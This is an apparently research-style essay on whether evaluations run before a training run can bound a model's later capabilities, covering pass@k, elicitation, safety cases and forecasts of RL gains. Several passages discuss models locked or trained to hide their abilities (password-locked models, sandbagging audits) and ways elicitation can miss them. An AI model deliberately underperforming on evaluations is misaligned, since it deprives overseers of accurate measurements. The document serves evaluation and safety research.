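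Better checking can have the same effect on the completion rate as making fewer mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 3% of steps but notices and repairs a third of its mistakes, only 2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the completion rate rises from 30% to 45%. Repairing two thirds raises it to 67%. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the coding gain to four behaviours, one of which is verification. Checking can also do harm if the agent changes something that was right.

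In the 40-step example, the model with 97% reliability per step already completes the task in nearly a third of attempts, so improving it is sharpening, and a few dozen attempts would have shown that the task was within reach. Testing can miss the same potential on a longer task. At 97% per step, a model completes a 400-step task about once in 200,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would include a success only 0.5% of the time. If its reliability rises to 99% per step, it completes the task in 1.8% of attempts, and its pass@256 is 99%. This looks like a new ability on a graph of pass@k, although the only change is that the model makes a third as many mistakes per step.

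### What many attempts before training can reveal

If training only made a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve, a developer could sample the original model many times on each dangerous task and treat every task it solved at least once as one the trained model might solve reliably. Some evidence supports using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, in this way. Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that pass@k at large k predicted a model's score after reinforcement learning much better than its accuracy after supervised fine-tuning did, and that higher accuracy after fine-tuning could even go with a lower final score.

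A base model's pass@256 can greatly overestimate the trained model's pass@1. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each of them the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. An overestimate is acceptable when pass@256 is used as a ceiling rather than a forecast. Lucky guesses also raise the estimate, because they make the base model look more capable than it is.

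Testing the original model is dangerously misleading when it never solves a task that the trained model often solves. This can happen when the model learns to combine skills, as the string and grammar experiments show, or when it learns to imitate a stronger teacher. In the string experiment, the model improved on long chains after practising only short ones, so the training set need not contain the dangerous task or anything as difficult.

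Sharpening can also explain why a model solves a problem after training that it failed on every attempt before, because no finite number of failures proves that success is impossible. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. That bound is 4.6% after 64 failures, 1.2% after 256, and 0.3% after 1,024. RL can make such rare successes common if it samples them often enough to reinforce them.

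RL training will often find strategies that an evaluation before training missed, because a training run makes far more attempts than a typical evaluation. Du and colleagues' CodeGym runs made about 410,000. If a useful strategy appears once in 100,000 attempts across the training tasks, a run of that size should produce it about four times, while a test with 1,024 attempts would have a 1% chance of producing it at all. The model also changes a little with each update, so a strategy that was very rare at the start may become more likely before it first appears in a training attempt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so the useful question is what the model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing.

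Testing many similar tasks together gives a tighter estimate. If a model fails all 256 attempts at each of 100 tasks, its average success rate across them is probably below about one in 8,500. Long agent tasks would make this test require a lot of compute. Many of the office trajectories are 100,000 tokens long, and 25,600 attempts of that length would take more than 2.5 billion tokens. The estimate would also apply only to the prompt, tools and sampling settings used in the test.

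The office experiment did not include a test of this kind on code. Its SWE-Bench Pro scores come from one attempt per task with greedy decoding, so they can't show how many of the 77 newly solved tasks the original model could have solved with more tries. Giving the original model 64 attempts at each of these tasks, with some randomness, would take about 4,900 attempts. Solving most of the tasks at least once would point strongly to sharpening. If it failed every attempt at most of them, its success rate on those tasks could be anywhere from zero to a few percent.

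## What an earlier evaluation must show to bound a later model

Repeated failure at a task is evidence that a model's success rate on it is low, but only for the model as tested, before any further training. A developer deciding whether to start a training run needs a limit on what the trained model will be able to do. Inferring that limit from an earlier test requires several further assumptions, any of which could be false.

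### Measurements, bounds and forecasts

Before the office training, Qwen3.5 scored 20.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. The table lists four kinds of claim that could start from that score. The numbers in its last two rows are invented.

| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The model passed 20.5% of the tasks in one attempt each, with this harness | Grading errors or broken tasks |
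| Lower bound | The model can pass at least about a fifth of tasks like these | Leaked solutions, or an unusually lucky test |
| Upper bound | After the planned training, it will pass no more than 35%, with 95% confidence | Claims of this kind failing more than one time in twenty |
| Forecast with an interval | After the planned training, it will pass between 22% and 32%, with 90% probability | Results falling outside such intervals more than one time in ten |

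Lower bounds on a model's capability are much easier to establish than upper bounds, because a lower bound needs only one method that works, while an upper bound has to cover every method someone might use, including those nobody has tried yet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a kind of memory error. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% result was therefore far below what the model could already do before any further training.

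*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when tested. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where a reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. A failed test shows only that the model didn't exhibit the capability. The definition of possession also excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning could bring out, so even a perfect search over prompts would not bound what the model could do after further training.

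A forecast usually relies on earlier training runs. Suppose a developer has records of n runs, and the next one is similar enough that each of the n + 1 is equally likely to produce the largest gain. The chance that the next run exceeds all the others is 1/(n + 1). With 19 earlier runs, the largest gain so far is an upper bound on the next run's gain with 95% confidence, but with three the confidence is 75%. If the next run uses a new kind of training data, these figures become doubtful, because the earlier runs may not be comparable to it.

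### The argument for a bound

Let s be the measured score and T the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. The elicitation gap, e, is the difference between the measured score and the best the model could do now with better prompting, tools or light training. If further training adds a gain g, the trained model stays below the threshold as long as

s + e + g < T.

An evaluation before training can support this conclusion if four premises hold:

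1. Elicitation: the test found the model's best present performance, so e is close to zero.
2. Gain: the further training adds at most a known amount, G.
3. Margin: the safety margin, T − s, is larger than G.
4. Coverage: the tests include every dangerous ability that the training could raise.

If the model scores 20% before training and training can add at most 15 percentage points, the trained model scores at most 35%, which is below the 50% threshold. The table shows how this conclusion fails when only one premise is false.

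| False premise | What happens | Final score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 + 15 | 35% | 50% |
| Elicitation | A better harness would already have given 40%, and training adds 15 | 55% | 50% |
| Gain | Training adds 35 points instead of 15 | 55% | 50% |
| Margin | The threshold is only 10 points above the measured score | 35% | 30% |
| Coverage | An ability nobody tested rises from 45% to 51% | 51% | 50% |

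The coverage failure is the hardest to notice, because every test the developer ran can give a reassuring result. A model trained on office tasks could improve no more than expected on spreadsheets and documents while its untested coding ability crosses a threshold.

Adding the elicitation gap to the gain is also a simplification, because training can change which tools are useful. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the Python interpreter lowered the untrained model's scores, so a tester seeking its best score would have removed the tool. After training, the model scored higher with the interpreter than the untrained model had without it. A developer should therefore allow for tools that don't help the model yet.

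A margin measured in percentage points can also look safer than it is. A model that scores zero, as the original Kimi K2.7 Code did on Terminal-Bench 4, may be nearly able to do the tasks or nowhere near it. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways to argue that an AI system is safe, recommends testing component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task to measure how close the model is to doing it.

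Each premise is also uncertain. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Errors can also add up across abilities. A developer who tests ten dangerous abilities and accepts a 1% chance of missing the limit on each could have up to a 10% chance of missing at least one limit.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might state its allowance for later gains. The example allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and harnesses, and for additional training using over 10% of the pretraining compute. Once later changes exceed the allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. This is a sensible way to decide when a bound no longer holds, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model will improve. DeepSeek's RL for R1 used only about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining.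 All of that training would have fit within the example's compute allowance, so the developer would have needed to expect a gain of that size from the start.

### Finding the model's best present performance

Testers rarely know a model's true ability, so they can't easily tell whether their methods have found all of it. To address this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, and compared the results with the model's performance with it.

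On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives the model much less information than a worked solution does and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the examples also mattered. When trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the password-locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples were used. On a task that involved explaining bugs in code, even good examples left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Fine-tuning can therefore fail to reveal an ability even when a tester has plenty of data.

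The researchers also tried RL, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but no examples of them. In coding, RL recovered most of the hidden performance when the locked model started from reasonably good answers. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never found a correct solution. The same problem keeps RL from teaching a model to combine skills when the model never succeeds by chance. So failing to bring out an ability with RL is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

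Other methods of hiding an ability are harder to undo. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with models locked by a more robust method based on circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability in both kinds of model. On programming tasks, the paper reports that only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked on the circuit-broken models. An elicitation method that works on multiple-choice questions may therefore fail on long, open-ended tasks, which are usually the ones that matter for a ceiling on agents.

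A model might also underperform deliberately, or behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models trained to hide their ability on some tests. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on one correct example of the tested task recovered full performance in every case. Fine-tuning on tasks where the models were not hiding their ability did not work.

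That failure is consistent with earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues. They found that examples from one area often unlocked performance in another, even when the two areas had different passwords, but in those experiments the model was hiding its ability in both areas. When they trained on an area that they had never locked, the effect was weak. So a developer that gets a model's best performance on spreadsheets hasn't shown that a coding test measures its best coding performance. The developer has to elicit the specific ability it wants to bound.

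Taylor and colleagues also found that the same fine-tuning sometimes improved models that weren't hiding any ability. This makes deliberate underperformance harder to detect, because improvement after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was holding back. It matters much less for setting an upper bound, because the higher score is a better starting point for estimating what further training could produce, whether the fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught a little of it.

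These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained their models to do the tasks well just before hiding that ability, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small test with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues had only ten trained models and used benchmarks with clear correct answers. The locking studies also test whether abilities a model already has can be recovered. Even a perfect elicitation method would support only the elicitation premise and would not show how much the model could learn.

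Testers need a rule for when to stop looking. In a 2024 post on safety cases, Anthropic proposed using the best available prompts, fine-tuning on the evaluation itself wherever possible, and reading transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model really attempted them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, suggest improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until failures no longer have superficial causes and further work brings little improvement. This standard is reasonable, but a tester who has run out of ideas will also see little improvement. Project Naptime's result came from using the model in a new way, which testers might not have found however much they refined the old one.

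A useful check for the office experiment would have been to fine-tune a copy of the original model on a few correct software repairs, then test it on SWE-Bench Pro. If that alone had raised the score to about 26%, most of the later coding gain could have been ability the first test missed. The August papers report no such check.

### Training a model towards the feared ability

A developer can also train a model to be as dangerous as possible under controlled conditions and then measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. Because the model's weights would be public, anyone with enough resources could train it further. Testing only the released version would have missed what others could turn it into.

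In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good RL software, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed refusals from the larger gpt-oss model and also trained copies of it for biology and cybersecurity with OpenAI's own RL methods. The biology training included web browsing, and the cybersecurity training used 264 competition challenges in a terminal. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High risk threshold in both areas.

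The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The trained model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point, and did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. Cybersecurity training had little effect. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the measurement uncertainty, and every version scored below o3. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the trained model did not reach High capability in either area.

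This is much better evidence about further training than an ordinary test, because the researchers did some of the training and measured the result. But the best score they reached is still only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. It becomes an upper bound only if no other method within the attacker's means would do much better.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why another method might produce a more capable model. Their training data was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. In cybersecurity, they did try supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. They did not test what an attacker with a larger budget, better data or a better harness could achieve.

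A useful bound must also include the number of attempts allowed. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

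The model failed the cybersecurity tasks mostly for reasons that had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with tools, overlooked hints and gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues think that security training helped so little because gpt-oss had already had extensive training as a general agent. But training on long office tasks might still reduce these weaknesses, which would be a case of far transfer. If more general weaknesses hold a model back, training directly on a feared ability may not be the most effective way to raise it. Nobody seems to have tested whether office training would have raised these security scores more than the security training did.

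Unlike a developer releasing a model to the public, one planning its own training run knows the method, data and budget in advance. Before an office run, it could train a copy of the model on code with the same budget and treat that copy's coding score as a ceiling for the office-trained model. This would work only if direct training on code always raised coding ability more than office training did. That is probably true in most cases, as it was when Xi and colleagues compared training on a shopping site with direct training in a grid world. But the gpt-oss result is a reason not to assume it, and a short trial of the office training would be a useful second check.

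### What to test before a run with no code in it

The subject of the training data doesn't reliably predict which abilities will change. In the Surge AI experiment, training on office tasks improved coding. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, mathematics training improved coding with RL but made it worse with SFT. A developer has to consider the training method as well as the subject, and can't leave an ability out of the evaluation just because no training task involves it.

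It makes more sense to begin with the harms that the developer is worried about. For each dangerous ability, the developer can ask how much margin remains and whether the training could plausibly improve it through shared tools, better work on long tasks or a teacher's habits. A reasonable starting list for something like the office run might be:

| Ability | Why office training might raise it | Suggested test before training |
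|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Both involve scattered information and long tasks, and the teacher codes well | Repository repairs, with many attempts on a sample |
| Finding and exploiting security weaknesses | Terminal use, persistence and checking are useful in both | Security challenges and longer exercises on a simulated network |
| Solving practical biology problems | Office tasks include web research, which can help find missing information | The same questions with and without a browser |
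| Carrying out AI research | It combines coding with long, loosely specified work | Research tasks that last several hours |
| Recalling specialist facts without tools | Office tasks teach few of them | A short question set |

The biology row is relevant even to a run on spreadsheets and calendars, because a model that gets better at finding and combining documents could improve on biology risk tests without learning any biology during training. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with a browser because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved results on such tests.

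Testing every ability thoroughly would take a lot of work, so the effort should depend on how far each ability is below its threshold. An ability far below may need only a quick test, while testing one close to the threshold requires fine-tuning, good tools and many attempts. Component tasks can show that a model is getting close before it completes the whole task, but they can also mislead. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component might look safe and still pick up what it lacks from information in its prompt.

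Some developers rely on warning signs, which are easier abilities they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the easier one by less than the time between tests, or both may appear together because they have a common cause. Far transfer makes a common cause more plausible. If office training improves a model's ability to stay on track through long tasks, as Ritchie and colleagues propose, it could raise coding, security and research skills in the same run. By the time a coding test detected the change, the other skills would already have improved.

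No one can prove that a list of relevant abilities is complete. Goemans and colleagues deal with this by separating conventional cyberattacks, which a developer can test for, from new kinds of attack, which it would have to watch for after release. Monitoring is a sensible addition, but it can't support a bound set before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. The coverage premise therefore always depends partly on judgement about which abilities could matter. That judgement should be more cautious when the training is varied and involves long tasks, because broad gains seem most likely under those conditions.

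### Inability arguments and the case against them

The four premises are a version of what safety researchers call an inability argument, an argument that a system can't cause a particular harm even with no safeguards in place. It is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety cases come from other industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction in the UK to the nuclear industry in 1965. There, developers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An AI developer following that practice would have to make the argument before a training run as well as before a release.

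Goemans and colleagues show how such an argument might work for cyberattacks. The developer identifies who might use the model, what they might do with it and which targets they might attack. It concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, assuming that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It then chooses tasks that stand in for the real activity, sets a score that would indicate a meaningful improvement in an attacker's ability, and tests the model. At each step the developer also lists defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false. For example, a government may have better training data than the evaluators, and so could get better performance from the same model.

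An inability argument is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well or on safeguards working. Anthropic's 2024 post called it probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* rates it as potentially strong evidence when the margin is large, and gives GPT-2 as an example of a model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This seems right, because although nobody has tried every possible way to improve GPT-2, it is so far from any dangerous ability that an imperfect test is enough.

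According to the same source, inability arguments are a poor fit for much more capable systems. A model that can do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the evaluation researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that inability arguments would fail within a year. Once a model passes the tests for dangerous abilities, the developer needs a different argument, usually that safeguards will prevent harm. Inability arguments can still be useful for abilities where the model remains far below the threshold.

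Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds within the current approach, however thorough the testing. They reason that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found a model's full ability, and that later training, tools or prompts may let the model succeed at a task it had failed. They are also sceptical of forecasts, since a developer would need to know that warning signs appear first and that it has tracked every change that could improve the model.

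Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse of an existing model. Evaluators can rule out misuse if they are better at finding dangerous uses than the people who might attempt them, even if they don't find everything the model could do. They can have this advantage if they have access to fine-tuning or unrestricted models and attackers do not, but they lose it if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. They are more pessimistic about a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

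The two sides disagree more about what to do when the evidence is incomplete than about the evidence itself. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could be false. They consider an explicit but imperfect argument better than an implicit one, and suggest setting thresholds low enough to absorb some errors. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to write down their assumptions, but they would have outside experts review them and would stop development, including training, if the justification was inadequate.

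Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test cannot by itself bound a later model. Their broader claim is too strong if an upper bound can have a limited scope and a stated chance of being wrong. For the office run, such a bound might be a 95% upper limit on the trained model's SWE-Bench Pro score in a particular harness. It would apply only to this base model, these 363 tasks, SFT on Kimi K2.6's trajectories and one epoch of RL. Repeated training runs could show whether the limit was reliable. A different teacher, more varied tasks or a better harness would require a new estimate, and the original one would not cover abilities that the developer had not tested.

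## Whether the gain from further training can be predicted

To set an upper limit on a trained model's score, a developer has to estimate how much training will add and allow a safety margin larger than that estimate. It can start the training, or a smaller version of it, and extrapolate from the early scores, or it can look at what similar training did to other models. Researchers have had some success in forecasting scores on the kind of task a model trains on. Forecasts for other kinds of task are much less reliable, and a developer about to train a model on office work would need such a forecast to predict its coding score.

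### Extending the curve of a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models by RL on mathematics problems and kept back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times. The team then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

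R(C) is the score after compute C, and R₀ is the score before RL. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The team usually left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores are often erratic.

In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The early data gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a new fit to the whole run gave 0.655. Three smaller runs with identical settings produced ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences under 0.02 as noise. The choice of curve mattered a lot, since a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same early data.

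This is a good result, but the forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. With the published values for this run (B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. Even if it had started from a score of zero, the second half of the run would have added only about 3 points, so a forecast of no change after 50,000 hours would have been nearly as accurate.

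The ceiling also depends on the training method, so the same model can have different ceilings. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but also raised C_mid more than fourfold, so the method with the higher ceiling scored lower early in training.

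All of these curves describe scores on held-out problems from the training collection. Scores on outside benchmarks generally rose too, but the team did not try to forecast them in the same way. In runs with small batches, progress on outside benchmarks stalled while the score on the held-out problems kept rising.

### Forecasts outside the trained domain

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether results from early in training can predict later ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute. The forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

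The coding ceilings fitted on LiveCodeBench show how little one can learn from an early curve. The team fitted each curve twice, measuring compute first in GPU-hours and then in training steps.

| Training data | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, using GPU-hours | Ceiling, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and code | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

For the model trained only on mathematics, the best-fitting ceiling was the highest value the procedure allowed, so the curve gave no bound. This model is the closest match to office training, because none of its training tasks came from the tested domain. For the other model, changing the unit of compute moved the fitted ceiling by more than 10 points, though the scores were the same. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading a fitted ceiling as a long-run limit.

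They also fitted a straight line, which has no ceiling, to the score against the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps, the line and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable, so a developer at that point would have had no sound way to choose between them. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off on several benchmarks, as the S-curve predicted.

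Results from a different base model would not have helped much either. The same mathematics training lowered Qwen's score on a tool-use benchmark from 30.9% to 22.7% but raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 43.3% to 52.6%.

Meta makes a more optimistic claim about its own model in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which reports that RL gains "predictably generalize" to tasks outside the training set. The post describes smooth improvement on a held-out evaluation, but no forecast that Meta made in advance and later checked. A curve that looks smooth afterwards may still have been hard to predict from its first half. The post also describes an abrupt change during training on some tests, where a penalty on thinking time led the model to shorten its reasoning sharply before its solutions grew longer again.

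Later RL scores are hard to predict from early ones, even on the training tasks. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each, and asked them to predict the rest. They compared every forecast with the guess that the last observed value would not change. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best curve-fitting method reduced the typical error by 62% relative to that guess. On RL rewards, the reduction was only 13%. The best language model, which was also given the run's settings and code, reduced the error by 43%. None of the methods reliably identified in advance which runs would fail.

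### Forecasts from smaller and earlier models

Researchers were forecasting coding scores before RL on checkable tasks became common. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that before training finished, the company registered a prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The prediction was extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and it was accurate. But OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others by difficulty, and hard problems are usually the ones that matter for estimating a ceiling on performance. The forecast was also for a larger pretraining run of a known kind, not for a change in what the model trains on.

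Researchers already disagreed about whether such forecasts can work in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed tasks on which small models performed at about chance level and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement per digit looks like a sudden jump.

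The critics' point is useful because it implies that forecasters should measure something that changes gradually, such as accuracy per digit. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this, although it isn't about language models. It found that a variant of chess's Elo rating was much easier to predict than an agent's average reward, and that forecasts of it held for up to 100 times more compute. But sudden jumps can still cause harm. An exploit either works or fails, so a developer still has to convert the gradual measure into a success rate, and a small error in the measure can become a large error in that rate.

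In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict jumps in ability. They found that training small models on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more task data made it appear earlier. By extrapolating this trend to zero task data, they could sometimes predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute. That range is short, and the method requires training data for the ability, but it is one of the few that can predict a jump while the ordinary score is still at chance.

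Another approach measures the gain from post-training in pretraining compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to raise the score as much. Most of the improvements surveyed, such as better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, which is another reason not to treat compute as a limit on the gain. These figures come from published successes on selected benchmarks, so they don't give a maximum for the next method.

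Later work connects pretraining to RL more directly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text, scored higher after a fixed amount of RL, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. But it found that the ceiling of an S-curve can't be estimated reliably unless the run is long enough to level off, and only its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, provided enough data. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a looser relationship, in which checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

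Predicting which problems will improve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two mathematics models with 1.5 billion parameters each, focusing on problems that the original models rarely solved. Different runs from the same base model tended to improve the same problems, so the gains were partly predictable in principle. Measurements available before training, including the model's success rate and that of a larger model, explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24% for the other, but 54% and 58% of the variation in final accuracy. This is encouraging for setting a ceiling, because a ceiling limits final accuracy rather than the gain.

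Gains from a single earlier run predicted those of a new run better than any of these measurements did. However, gains on one base model had a correlation of only 0.25 with gains on the other, so a developer's records of past training are much less useful when the base model changes. Duan studied only mathematics, so this result doesn't show that earlier runs can predict far transfer.

### Sizing a safety margin

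The gain a developer measured in an earlier run, in percentage points, is not a reliable allowance for the next run, because the same number of points can represent very different amounts of improvement. The office training raised the SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%, a gain of 5.8 points. Adding 5.8 points would nearly quadruple a score of 2%, but would take a score of 95% above the maximum of 100%.

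Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The coding gain is a shift of

ln(0.263/0.737) − ln(0.205/0.795) ≈ 0.325,

which multiplies the odds by about 1.38. On the held-out office tasks, the rise from 10% to 27.5% is a shift of about 1.23, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. The table applies each of these shifts to other starting scores.

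| Starting score | Adding 5.8 points | Coding shift (0.325) | Office shift (1.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 2.75% | 6.5% |
| 20.5% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 47% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 58% | 77% |
| 95% | 100.8% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

A margin of 5.8 points would be more than enough for a coding shift that starts at 2%, but too small for the same shift starting at 50%. A model at 50% would gain 27 points if the dangerous ability improved as much as the trained one did.

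To set a margin, the developer can subtract the largest shift in score that it wants to allow from the danger threshold. The result is the highest score at which training could safely begin.

| Danger threshold | Highest starting score for a shift of 0.325 | Highest starting score for a shift of 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 42% | 23% |
| 90% | 87% | 72% |

At a threshold of 50%, the margin is 8 points for the smaller shift and 27 for the larger. The shift is hard to choose. The confidence interval for the coding gain, 2.9 to 8.6 points, corresponds to shifts between about 0.17 and 0.46, and with only one earlier run, there is an even chance that the next comparable run will gain more. Compute-equivalent gains offer a rough check. If ten times more pretraining raised the log-odds on a task by 1, an improvement equivalent to five times the compute would add 0.7, and one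 equivalent to twenty times would add 1.3.

Applying one shift to every starting score is an assumption. In the office run, the shift ranged from 0.11 on Terminal-Bench 2 to 0.49 on Toolathlon and 1.23 on the held-out tasks. In the later run that trained Kimi K2.7 Code on coding tasks, the shift was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.79 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Small samples explain some of this variation, but these results give no reason to expect a constant shift.

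A simplified mathematical model by Cheng and colleagues suggests when a shift might carry over to another task. It treats RL as changing how often a language model chooses each of several strategies. When the language model trains on one task, its log-odds of choosing a workable strategy on another task shift c times as much as on the training task, where c measures how much its representations of the two tasks overlap. If this applied to the office run, c between office work and coding would be about 0.26. But nobody knows how to measure c for real tasks before training, and the mathematical model assumes that strategies that work on one task also work on the other. If none of the strategies that training favours works on the new task, performance there falls.

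Average success rates can mislead here, as they do with pass@k. If a model succeeds half the time on every task, a log-odds shift of 1.23 raises its average from 50% to 77%. If it succeeds 1% of the time on half the tasks and 99% on the other half, its average is also 50%, but the same shift raises it only to about 51.5%. A developer therefore needs the success rate on each task, which takes repeated attempts to measure.

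Performance on some individual tasks also changes far more than the average. After mathematics training, Gemma's average score on BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles, fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one of those puzzles, the original model failed all 1,024 attempts and the trained model succeeded in 749. The 95% upper bound on the original success rate is 0.29%, so the shift in log-odds was probably at least 6.8, more than five times the shift on the office tasks. If that puzzle had stood for a dangerous task, a margin based on the average change would not have covered the increase.

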